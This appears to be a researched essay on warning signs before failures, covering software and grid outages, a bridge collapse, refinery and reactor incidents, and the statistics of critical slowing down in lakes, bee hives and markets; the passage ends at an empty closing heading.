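CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between a new type of update, which had 21 fields, and the program that read it, which received only 20 values. This did no harm at first, because every update had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never tried to read a value there. On 19 July an update required a specific match in the 21st field, and the program crashed the whole computer when it tried to read the missing value.

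Customers could not have foreseen the failure by monitoring their computers, which were healthy until CrowdStrike's update arrived. The program that checked each update before release wrongly assumed that all 21 values would be available. CrowdStrike's tests also missed the flaw, because all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard for the 21st value.

CrowdStrike also relied on the success of four earlier updates of this type. Four successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, by the formula for short records. These four were even weaker evidence because none of them used the faulty field.

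A simple check that the two numbers matched would have found the flaw before the software's release on 28 February, 142 days before the crash. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote such a check on the day of the crash. A large program contains too many things that ought to match for anyone to test them all, although it is easy to see afterwards which check was missing.

Releasing the update in stages would have been a more realistic protection, because it doesn't depend on guessing what might be wrong. CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million Windows devices crashed. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed, which would have warned the company before the update reached the rest. The company already released new versions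 of its main software in stages, and after the crash it began doing the same for these smaller updates. However, a slower release leaves some customers unprotected for longer, because the updates help detect new kinds of attack.

### The outages of November 2026

Staged release works less well when a flaw appears only under particular conditions. In July 2026, Microsoft began rolling out a fix to the gateway servers for its email and office software. The fix contained a defect that made servers freeze under heavy load, but Microsoft saw no ill effects for more than three months, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026). Outlook had an outage on 12 November, when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak.

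Microsoft (2026) says that this combination was within the normal operating range and would have been harmless without the defect. An ordinary load alarm would therefore not have sounded. The defect had reduced the load the servers could handle, but the alarm thresholds would still have reflected the old limit. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) puts the loss of capacity at 14% and reports that more than 80% of the affected gateway servers stopped responding. Testing the servers at the load seen in the outage, with the fix installed, might have revealed the problem months earlier.

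The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs across the United States for more than four hours. A router that the contractor L3Harris had been installing in El Dorado, Arkansas, flooded the FAA's network with messages, which made radar and communications unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centers that direct high-altitude flights. Nearly 10,000 flights were canceled (Burke 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while the manufacturer, HPE, said its device had worked exactly as configured.

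The FAA outage had clearer advance warnings than the AWS, CrowdStrike or Microsoft failures. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that technicians had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October, 23 days before the outage. Another router, installed in Texas a few weeks before the outage, had also had problems. On the day of the outage, the new router had trouble connecting, and the FAA's head told Congress that the technician "forced it through".

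Whether a failed installation is a good indicator depends on how often installations fail without serious consequences. L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic, and some of those may also have needed a second attempt. Even so, suppose postponing the installation to investigate would have cost $10,000, and a nationwide stop costs $100 million. By the cost rule, postponing would be worthwhile if it prevented a stop at least once in 10,000 cases.

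Better monitoring might have raised a second alarm during the installation. It would have come only after the flood of messages began, but it could have shortened the outage. Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that the Transportation Secretary told senators that L3Harris had not watched the network adequately and that the FAA's own monitoring needed to improve. The network stabilized once the contractor blocked traffic from the sites in Arkansas and Texas.

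Several other organizations had outages within days, and some people on social media suspected a hidden connection. The table below is based mostly on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| November 2026 | Organization | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Microsoft | A defect in a July fix, exposed by load |
| 13 | FAA | A router installation |
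| 16 | United Airlines | A system outage, with no detailed cause |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 | Marriott | A technical issue, with no detailed cause |
| 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Random events often cluster, so seven outages in six days could be a coincidence. If outages like these happen independently about twice a week on average, the chance of seven or more in a particular week is about 0.5%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 21%. If the average is one a week, the chance over a year falls to about 0.4%. The plausibility of a coincidence therefore depends heavily on the base rate, which is hard to estimate because journalists pay more attention to small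 outages after a big one. In an ordinary week, Marriott's sign-in problems might not have made national news.

The separate explanations are better evidence against a common cause than any such calculation. Microsoft's defect dated from July, for example, and the FAA's trouble began with one router in Arkansas. At least four of the seven outages involved an update, installation or maintenance, but large organizations change their systems constantly, so this doesn't show that the outages were connected. It suggests only that engineers should watch a system more closely while they are changing it, and be ready to undo the change.

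The same underlying problem can also make outages more frequent even if each has a different trigger. AI tools have been finding many security flaws, and organizations are rushing to install the fixes, which can break their systems. The US director of national intelligence said that this had happened at the NSA after an alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI, and the stated causes of the others don't include urgent security fixes. To find out whether hurried patching is making outages more common, a researcher would need to count them over many months before and after the rush began.

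## Power grids, bridges and hazardous plants

Bridges, refineries and reactors usually deteriorate over months or years, and a power grid can show strain for days before it collapses, so engineers often have more time to notice trouble than they do with software. In several of the best-documented failures, they had enough time but were measuring something other than the weakness that led to the failure.

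### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The outage affected 55 million people, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026). It was Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

Grid operators control voltage mainly through *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and electrical equipment without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Transmission lines absorb it when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so reducing the flow of power along a line tends to raise the voltage. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so each region needs its own equipment to control it.

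The timeline below combines Bialek's account with ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation by the association of European grid operators.

| Time | Event | Time left before total collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | Large voltage swings begin | 2 hours |
| 12:03 | Voltage and power oscillate for about 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
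| 12:19 | A second, slower oscillation lasts about 3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 12:32:00 | Output from large wind and solar plants starts to fall | 84 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts | 27 seconds |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts | 8 seconds |
| 12:33:17 | More wind and solar plants disconnect, removing 928 megawatts | 7 seconds |
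| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 5 seconds |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | 0 |

The operators' response to the oscillations contributed to the collapse. Following a protocol agreed with France, they reconnected ten transmission lines and cut exports. Both steps reduced the load on individual lines, which raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations.

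When the voltage later rose, the operators needed to reconnect those coils, but in Spain people had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the coils' capacity was connected. According to Bialek, about half of such coils in France can connect automatically.

Other defenses were weak. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so each plant that disconnected pushed the voltage up further. Conventional power stations could adjust how much they absorbed, but they absorbed less than 75% of what the operator requested. As the frequency fell, an automatic system cut off customers to balance supply and demand. This would help in an ordinary power shortage, but here it raised the voltage again. Investigators concluded, however, that blocking it would not have saved the grid.

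Voltage readings on the main network gave little sign of danger. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that the network was at only 417.9 kilovolts where the Granada transformer disconnected, so an alarm set at 435 kilovolts would not have gone off there beforehand. The voltage was probably rising too fast for the equipment between the main network and the plants to adjust, and so became too high on the plants' side first. Some plants had also set their automatic cut-offs below the required level.

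The official scale for classifying grid incidents captured little of the trouble before the blackout. According to a section of the final report, reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the oscillations met none of the scale's criteria. Spain's voltage was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds, but the scale counts only episodes longer than 30 seconds.

*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, describes two warning signs in the week before the blackout. On 22 April the voltage in the southwest rose by about 20 kilovolts in under two minutes, to more than 435 kilovolts, and some large customers' equipment disconnected. Two days later it fell just as fast. On the night before the blackout, a power station due to help control voltage in the southwest became unavailable. The grid operator,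 Red Eléctrica, judged that it didn't need a replacement for the daytime. That left fewer large voltage-controlling generators running than on any earlier day of 2025.

EPRI argues that the voltage had become oversensitive to small changes, which operators cannot detect by checking only whether its level is within a limit. Measuring how far the voltage moves after each switching action would come closer to Cook's idea of how much room operators have left. EPRI also thinks hydroelectric plants might have helped that morning because they start quickly. It notes that the public reports don't explain why operators did not use them.

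The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, which matters because they and Red Eléctrica blame each other for the blackout. The utilities' association insists the weakness in voltage control had already produced multiple alerts, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), but its members face proceedings of their own. In December 2026 Spain's regulator was preparing the first penalties, for minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

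If the voltage swings count as an alarm, the lead time was two hours on the day, or six days from the first episode. Nobody has published how many similar swings in earlier months did not lead to a blackout. EPRI describes frequent disconnections from high voltage in recent years, so the alarm's precision was probably low, but it may still have been high enough to justify acting. Suppose that running extra voltage-controlling plants for a day costs €1 million and would prevent a blackout costing €1 billion. By the cost rule, running them is worthwhile whenever the chance of a blackout that day exceeds 1 in 1,000.

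### When the alarm itself fails

Unlike the operators in Spain, those at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy did not have working instruments during the blackout of 14 August 2003, which spread across eight American states and part of Canada. Their alarm software stopped at about 2:14 pm and no one in the control room noticed, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The uncontrollable cascade began only when a fourth line failed at about 4:06.

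So the operators had nearly two hours to act after the software failed, and an hour after the first line was lost. They spent much of that time believing the grid was healthy, because an alarm that has failed is as silent as one that has detected no trouble. Neighboring utilities telephoned about problems on the lines, but FirstEnergy's operators discounted the calls because their own screens showed nothing wrong. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed and restarted them, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

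A regular test signal would have exposed the fault with little effort, because when the signal stops arriving, operators know that they can no longer take an absence of alarms to mean that all is well. But NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the body that sets North American grid standards, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. It puts the responsibility on the people and organizations that had left problems such as untrimmed trees uncorrected. A working alarm would have given the operators time to act, but they would still have had to use that time.

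### The Minneapolis bridge

The I-35W highway bridge in Minneapolis fell into the Mississippi during the evening rush hour on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. According to NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), the bridge's federal "sufficiency rating", used in allocating repair money, dropped from 75.5 out of 100 in 1990 to 46.5 in 1991 and never recovered. In 2006 inspectors rated the structure above the piers 4 ("poor") on a scale from 0 to 9 and recommended eventually replacing the whole bridge.

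Although the bridge was labeled "structurally deficient" sixteen years before it collapsed, the label gave officials no reason to close it. PBS's *Design Flaw Cited in Investigation of Minnesota Bridge Collapse* counts more than 77,000 American bridges with that label, and nearly all of them stayed up. If one of them collapsed like this every year, the label would imply an annual risk of 1 in 77,000. With a loss of $1 billion per collapse, the cost rule would justify spending about $13,000 a year on each labeled bridge to remove that risk. That might pay for another inspection, but it would not come close to paying for a new bridge. Officials could still use the label to rank bridges for repair over decades.

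The label also had little to do with the collapse. The bridge failed at its *gusset plates*, the flat pieces of steel that join the beams. American City & County's *NTSB says design flaw contributed to Minneapolis bridge collapse* reported that the plates at eight of the bridge's 112 joints were only half as thick as they should have been. The designers had made the mistake in the 1960s. Inspectors grade a bridge against its condition when new, so plates that had been too thin since the bridge opened did not lower its rating.

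Engineers studied the bridge closely and still missed the problem with its gusset plates. The state was worried about cracks from repeated loading, which it had found in other bridges of that age, so it commissioned the University of Minnesota to study the risk. The researchers attached strain gauges to the beams, drove trucks of known weight across and built computer models of the stresses, but they put no gauges on the gusset plates and left the plates out of the models. Their 2001 report concluded that cracking in the main structure was unlikely and that the state could put off replacing the bridge. Consultants who studied the bridge again from 2003 assumed that the plates met the design standard.

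The university may well have been right about cracking, which was what it had been asked about, but officials treated its answer as reassurance about the whole bridge. Renovations in 1977 and 1998 had made the bridge heavier, and on the day it fell, contractors had placed equipment and piles of sand and gravel above the weak section.

One visible sign did involve the part that failed, as photographs from 2003 showed that some of the gusset plates had bowed. But the NTSB found that inspectors generally paid too little attention to such distortion, and that engineers routinely left gusset plates out when calculating how much load a bridge could carry. The better response was therefore to redo that calculation for similar bridges with the plates included, as the NTSB recommended. This is far more likely to find the flaw than another round of ratings, because it directly tests whether the plates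 are strong enough.

The poor rating counts as a hit under a simple scoring rule because a collapse followed, but this was mostly luck. If the state had removed the rust and repaired every crack, the rating would have improved even though the plates were just as thin.

### Injury rates and explosions

Refinery managers can make a similar mistake if they use injury rates to measure both personal safety and process safety. *Personal safety* concerns common accidents such as falls, burns and crushed fingers, which usually hurt one person. *Process safety* means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control so that they don't cause a fire, explosion or toxic release. Injury rates are a tempting measure of both because companies can count injuries every month, whereas a refinery may go decades without a major explosion.

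On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. The level gauge wrongly showed the liquid falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid overflowed into an old vent stack that opened to the air, formed a vapor cloud and ignited. The dead were contractors in and around nearby temporary trailers.

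The refinery's injury rate had been improving. An independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined BP's five American refineries and reported in 2007 that the company had mistaken better injury figures for evidence that its processes were safe. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, reached the same conclusion. Even if workers had reported every injury, the rate would not have shown whether the processes were safe, because a campaign to make people hold handrails can prevent many falls without fixing a broken level gauge.

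The operating records held more relevant evidence. The Chemical Safety Board found that most of the tower's 17 startups in the previous five years had involved abnormally high pressure or liquid levels. BP did not investigate these startups as near misses. Between 1994 and 2004, there had also been eight serious incidents involving the same vent stack, six of which released vapor at or near ground level. These records tracked the kind of failure that caused the explosion, in some cases years before it happened.

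Defenders of injury rates usually appeal to Herbert Heinrich, an insurance investigator who proposed in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If all three have the same causes, reducing the small accidents should reduce the large ones. Yorio and Moore (2018) found some support for this in a study of more than 25,000 American mining establishments, where less severe injuries helped predict deaths. But most workplace deaths involve one person and a familiar hazard such as a vehicle or a fall, so the finding is much weaker evidence about explosions, which can have quite different causes.

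### The reactor with good indicators

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which also belonged to FirstEnergy, shows that even indicators designed for process safety can miss a serious weakness. In March 2002 workers found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining, roughly a third of an inch thick, held back the high-pressure water.

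Two years earlier, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had introduced performance indicators for every plant, including unplanned shutdowns, the availability of safety equipment and coolant leaks. It graded each indicator green, white, yellow or red, and Davis-Besse's were green. The leak was well below the one gallon a minute that the license allowed from unidentified sources. A leak that small would be minor in most places, but this one was dripping acid onto the vessel.

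Staff had seen other signs. Acid deposits had built up on the lid, and rust particles were clogging the filters on radiation monitors. By late 2001 workers were changing those filters about every other day instead of about once a month. Each sign had a harmless explanation, and staff kept treating the symptoms by cleaning and replacing equipment.

The warning that did work came from similar reactors, where inspectors found dangerous cracks in the same parts in 2001. The NRC considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of that year, but let it run until mid-February 2002. The lining held for those extra weeks, so the inspection found the hole before it caused an accident.

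### What replaced them, and whether it works

After Davis-Besse, the NRC ordered plants to inspect their vessel lids directly, on a schedule that depended on how vulnerable each lid was. In 2006 it also added *safety culture*, meaning how seriously an organization takes safety in practice, to its regular oversight. Direct inspection seems more reliable, because inspectors who look at the bare metal don't have to infer its condition.

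The oil and chemical industries adopted new indicators after Texas City. Britain's safety regulator published a guide to them in 2006, and the American Petroleum Institute followed in 2010 with a standard that has four tiers:

- Tier 1 counts the most serious releases of dangerous material.
- Tier 2 counts smaller releases.
- Tier 3 counts demands on safety equipment, such as a relief valve opening or a process going beyond its safe limits.
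- Tier 4 tracks whether people are doing the work that prevents releases, such as finishing overdue inspections.

Most of Texas City's abnormal startups would have counted as Tier 3 events. Events in the lower tiers are more frequent and come earlier, but they are less closely connected to major accidents. For example, a count of finished inspections doesn't measure whether the inspectors looked at the right part.

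There is little evidence that these indicators predict major accidents, mainly because the accidents are rare. Suppose a refinery has a major explosion on average once every 2,000 years of operation. The roughly 130 refineries in the United States would then have one about every 15 years, and researchers would wait more than a century for eight cases. Even if the indicators predicted all eight, their true miss rate could still be 31%.

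Researchers therefore mostly test whether an indicator predicts smaller events. Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet (2011), in *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks*, compared staff surveys at a Norwegian oil company's facilities with the number of oil and gas leaks. Facilities with worse survey answers tended to have more leaks afterwards. This is useful evidence because many explosions can't happen without a leak, but whether a leak ignites and how far the fire spreads depend on other things.

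Companies also kept celebrating low injury rates, the old measure of safety. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that Transocean owned, partly to recognize seven years without an injury that made a worker miss a day of work. The well blew out that evening and killed 11 people.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused an accident but didn't. Near misses give engineers more cases to study than accidents do, and they show which safeguards failed and which one held. They are most informative when someone estimates how close the event came to an accident.

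To estimate how close a reactor came to an accident, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mark the failed parts as broken in a model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. They put the chance that the damaged reactor lid at Davis-Besse would lead to core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Adding up such estimates gives a rough accident rate before any accident has happened. For example, ten events with a 1% chance each imply an expected 0.1 accidents. But the result depends on the model, which can leave out the part that later fails, as the models of the Minneapolis bridge did.

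Some of the best statistical evidence on whether organizations learn from near misses comes from aviation. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) covers American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but did not improve after those that lacked a clear sign of danger. People seem to take the second kind as proof that the system works, much as the staff at Texas City came to regard abnormal startups as normal. A reporting system will therefore do little good unless somebody picks out the events that look harmless but needed luck to end well.

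A recent failure of this kind occurred on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB afterwards searched existing records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found that helicopters and commercial planes had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. That is about 13 times a day, too many to treat each one as an emergency. But in 85 cases the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

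Those 85 cases, about two a month, were few enough to investigate individually. They also pointed to a precaution that would have been far less disruptive than closing the airport, which was to keep helicopters off the part of their route near the airport whenever planes were using the runway the jet had been approaching. The NTSB recommended this in March 2025. The FAA had the data to reach the same conclusion before the collision, but it had not searched the data for that pattern and acted on it.

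## Whether a general statistical warning sign exists

Most of the useful indicators so far depend on knowing how a particular system fails. A bank supervisor has to know that fast loan growth often precedes failure, and an engineer has to know that gusset plates can buckle. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) collects evidence for a sign that might work without such knowledge, because it should appear in lakes, climates, brains and perhaps financial markets as they approach a tipping point.

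### Critical slowing down

A *tipping point* is a threshold at which a small change in conditions sends a system into a very different state because feedback amplifies the change. Suppose a fishery raises its catch a little every year. At first, if a cold winter kills some of the fish, the population soon recovers. As the catch nears the most the population can sustain, recovery takes longer, and at the tipping point the population doesn't recover at all. This slowing of recovery is called *critical slowing down*. Mathematicians have proved that it occurs in any continuous model approaching the standard kind of tipping point, and in most models it begins well before the threshold.

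The most direct way to detect slower recovery is to disturb the system slightly and time how long it takes to recover. That is seldom practical with a lake or a climate, but natural disturbances happen all the time, and slower recovery from them changes the measurements in two ways. Each measurement resembles the previous one more closely (higher *autocorrelation*) because earlier disturbances have not worn off. The measurements also swing more widely because new disturbances add to what remains of the old ones.

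A simple model, the first-order autoregression, shows how the two are related. Let *y*ₙ be the system's distance from its normal level at reading *n*. Then

*y*ₙ₊₁ = *a* × *y*ₙ + *σ* × *e*ₙ,

where *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains at the next reading, *e*ₙ is a random number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and *σ* sets the typical size of a new shock. The new shock is independent of the past, so its variance adds to what is left of the old variance. If the variance *V* is steady from one reading to the next, then *V* = *a*²*V* + *σ*², which gives

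*V* = *σ*² / (1 − *a*²).

With *a* = 0.5, half of a disturbance is gone by the next reading, and the variance is 1.33*σ*². With *a* = 0.9, half of it takes between six and seven readings to disappear, and the variance is 5.26*σ*². Shocks of the same size therefore produce about four times the variance, and the typical swing is about twice as wide. As *a* approaches 1, the variance grows without limit.

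The formula also shows why wider swings are ambiguous. Doubling the size of the shocks quadruples the variance too, even if *a* stays the same. A rise in variance may therefore mean that the system has become fragile, or only that the shocks have become larger. A rise in autocorrelation is better evidence of slower recovery, though it can also mislead if the shocks start to last longer.

### Which failures should show the sign

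A slow weakness should produce the warning sign if it gradually reduces the system's ability to recover from small disturbances. An outside shock should not, since a ship heading for a bridge doesn't change how the bridge responds to traffic. Self-reinforcing failures may or may not produce the sign. Recovery should slow down if conditions drift slowly toward the point where the feedback takes over. But a sudden trigger can start the same feedback while the system is still far from that point, as when a brief network fault sets off so many retries that a busy online service stays overloaded.

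A system can also cross the threshold by chance, if enough ordinary disturbances happen to push it the same way. The ecologist John Drake suggested that such events might be predictable, because variance and autocorrelation tend to rise just before them. Boettiger and Hastings (2013) replied in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* with a simulation and a result from the mathematics of rare events. If the threshold is a distance *L* away and the noise has strength *σ*, the expected wait for a crossing grows in proportion to exp(*L*²/*σ*²), while the duration of the crossing itself grows only as log(*L*/*σ*). Moving the threshold from 3*σ* to 4*σ* away makes the wait about 1,100 times longer, but the crossing only about a quarter longer. The system therefore spends a very long time near its normal level, with nothing to detect, and then crosses the threshold quickly.

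Variance and autocorrelation rise during the crossing, as Drake observed. But Boettiger and Hastings found the same rise during large swings in a simulated system that has only one stable state and so cannot tip. The rise shows that a large swing is under way, not that a collapse is more likely than usual.

Some tipping points don't produce the sign either. Boettiger and colleagues reviewed models in which a population's variance falls before it goes extinct, and one in which the sign appears only in the number of juveniles. They also described systems that slow down as expected but then change smoothly, without a tipping point. Someone who doesn't know which kind of system they are watching cannot tell whether rising variance means a tipping point is approaching.

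### Experiments and historical records

The best evidence for critical slowing down comes from experiments. Researchers have pushed laboratory populations of yeast, cyanobacteria and water fleas toward collapse and detected the expected changes beforehand. Carpenter and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a whole lake in Wisconsin, described in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). They added predatory fish over three years to destabilize the food web, and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing, but some of that time may not count as lead time because the food web was already reorganizing.

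These experiments show that the sign is real, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers had good reason to expect a collapse, caused it gradually and had something to compare it with. People who study past events usually have none of these advantages. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes sediments from a lake that flickered between clear and murky for years before it turned murky permanently. Scheffer and colleagues cite a study that found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate shifts it examined, including the one about 34 million years ago that left Antarctica covered in ice. Eight out of eight is still compatible with a true miss rate of 31%, and a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from a study of shifts alone.

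Choosing past shifts to study creates another problem, which Boettiger and Hastings call the prosecutor's fallacy. In 1968 the California Supreme Court overturned a conviction that relied on a claim that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a witness's description. The figure did not show that the defendant was probably guilty, because in a city of millions several people might match. Similarly, a stable system is very unlikely to collapse by chance in any given year, but a researcher who searches a long record for collapses may well find some that happened by chance.

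In Boettiger and Hastings's simulations, many of the 266 populations that died out by chance had shown rising variance and autocorrelation, although conditions had stayed constant. A historian who looked only at these 266 cases might count many of them as successful warnings. Experiments with repeated trials avoid this bias because researchers analyze every trial, including those without a collapse.

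### How often the alarm is false

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, estimated the error rates of warning signs in three records: a simulated population, a tank of water fleas from one of the successful experiments, and an Antarctic ice core from the study of climate shifts. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system drifting toward a tipping point. They generated 500 artificial records from each model and tested whether a rising trend in variance could tell the two groups apart. They compared this test with a *likelihood method*, which compares how probable a record is under each model.

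| Record | Readings | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: likelihood | Detection at 5% false alarms: variance | Detection at 5% false alarms: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 35% | 5% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 93% | 0% | 5% | 100% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, an alarm based on variance was hardly better than guessing, even though the artificial records fitted the theory's assumptions. The likelihood method's perfect score on the ice core is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test records came from the same two models that the method compares, and a real climate shift might follow neither model.

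Boettiger and Hastings chose a tank of water fleas because the population's variance had visibly risen before it crashed. An experimenter with many tanks can show that variance tends to rise before a collapse, but that doesn't give someone watching a single tank a usable warning.

Lakes should be a good test, since ecologists developed much of the theory with lakes in mind. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) used plankton records from nine lakes. Treating plant and animal plankton separately gave them 18 cases, only four of which appeared to include a true tipping point. From these cases they had 44 time series that were approaching a tipping point and 242 that were not.

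Most indicators did no better than chance. The best method combined several plankton series and classified 71% of yearly cases correctly, with an uncertainty range of 47% to 87%. The traditional method, which looks for a trend in one series at a time, classified only 29% correctly. These results probably overstate the methods' accuracy, because O'Brien and colleagues prepared the data in whichever way worked best for the lakes that did tip.

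They also tested EWSNet, a machine-learning program that estimates the probability of a tipping point from patterns in its training data. One version detected 92% of the approaching tipping points in monthly data but gave false alarms in 80% of the other cases, a likelihood ratio of 1.15. About 15% of the series were approaching a tipping point, so an alarm would raise the probability from about 15% to about 17%. Another version, trained on rescaled data, detected 12% and gave false alarms in 23% of the other cases, so a tipping point was less likely when it gave an alarm than when it didn't.

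EWSNet's designers recommend training it further on data that resemble the system of interest. O'Brien and colleagues skipped this step because they wanted to test EWSNet as a general tool. The extra training might help a lot, but producing suitable data requires a good model of the particular lake, and anyone who has such a model may not need a general detector.

### Honey bee colonies

For *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) studied ten hives in northern Italy. They treated five against a parasitic mite and left the other five infested. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the infested ones collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. The table gives the AUC of three indicators for telling the two groups apart.

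| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they rose in healthy hives too. A fall in average temperature was a better warning sign, probably because bees keep their hive warm and a weak colony does this less well. Ten hives are too few for precise estimates, so the ranking of these indicators could change in a larger study.

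The researchers' simulations suggest that more hives would not solve the main problem, which is how long a warning signal takes to detect. In a standard model of a bee colony, one year of data never gave a lasting, statistically significant signal, however often the researchers sampled it. A clear signal took about 1,600 days of data, but mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

### Financial crashes and power grids

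In financial markets, the two signs often disagree. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, examined 115 years of the Dow Jones index. Variance rose strongly before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, but autocorrelation did not clearly rise before any of them. They concluded that the market had not been recovering more slowly. The shocks had probably been growing, which corresponds to a rise in *σ* rather than *a*.

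Rising variance might still be a useful alarm, whatever its cause. It gave 16 alarms, and Guttal and colleagues count nine as correct because a major crash or a smaller crisis followed. However, they set no fixed limit on how long that could take. One of the nine came about three years before the 1929 crash, and another began more than four years before the crash of 2000. If the crash or crisis has to follow within a year of the alarm's start, only seven of the 16 alarms were correct, and the crash of 2000 counts as missed.

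A study of more recent crashes fits the theory better. In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma (2026) analyzed seven crashes in bitcoin futures, in which falling prices forced indebted traders to sell, which pushed prices down further. The study processed the data in 39 ways. For five of the crashes, price autocorrelation rose beforehand in at least two thirds of these versions, while for the other two it rose in a tenth or fewer. Those two crashes followed unexpected news about tariffs, so they look like external shocks.

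Garcia Seuma came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and calls it a hypothesis. The classification also takes some judgment. A third crash, in April 2025, also involved tariffs, but he groups it with the gradual ones because traders knew the date of the announcement in advance. He doesn't report how often price autocorrelation rises in the same way when no crash follows, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the five successes.

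He did make that comparison for another pattern, using 300 ordinary periods. Before all six crashes with suitable data, the balance between aggressive buying and selling became less variable, which is the opposite of what critical slowing down predicts. The pattern was very unlikely to be a coincidence across the six crashes, but two of them looked much like ordinary periods, so it would be a poor alarm for any single crash. In *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026), a score combining variance and autocorrelation in small investors' trading was little better than chance at predicting abrupt changes in how large investors' trades affect prices (AUC 0.504 to 0.560).

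Power grids look more promising in theory, because engineers understand the equations that govern them. Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues (2013) found in *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* that voltage variance gave a good early warning of voltage collapse in three small grid models. But *Critical slowing-down as indicator of approach to the loss of stability* (2013), which simulated two standard test networks, cautions that similar patterns can appear before a grid starts to recover more slowly from disturbances. Neither result gives a false-alarm rate for a working grid.

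### How far to trust a sign that needs no theory

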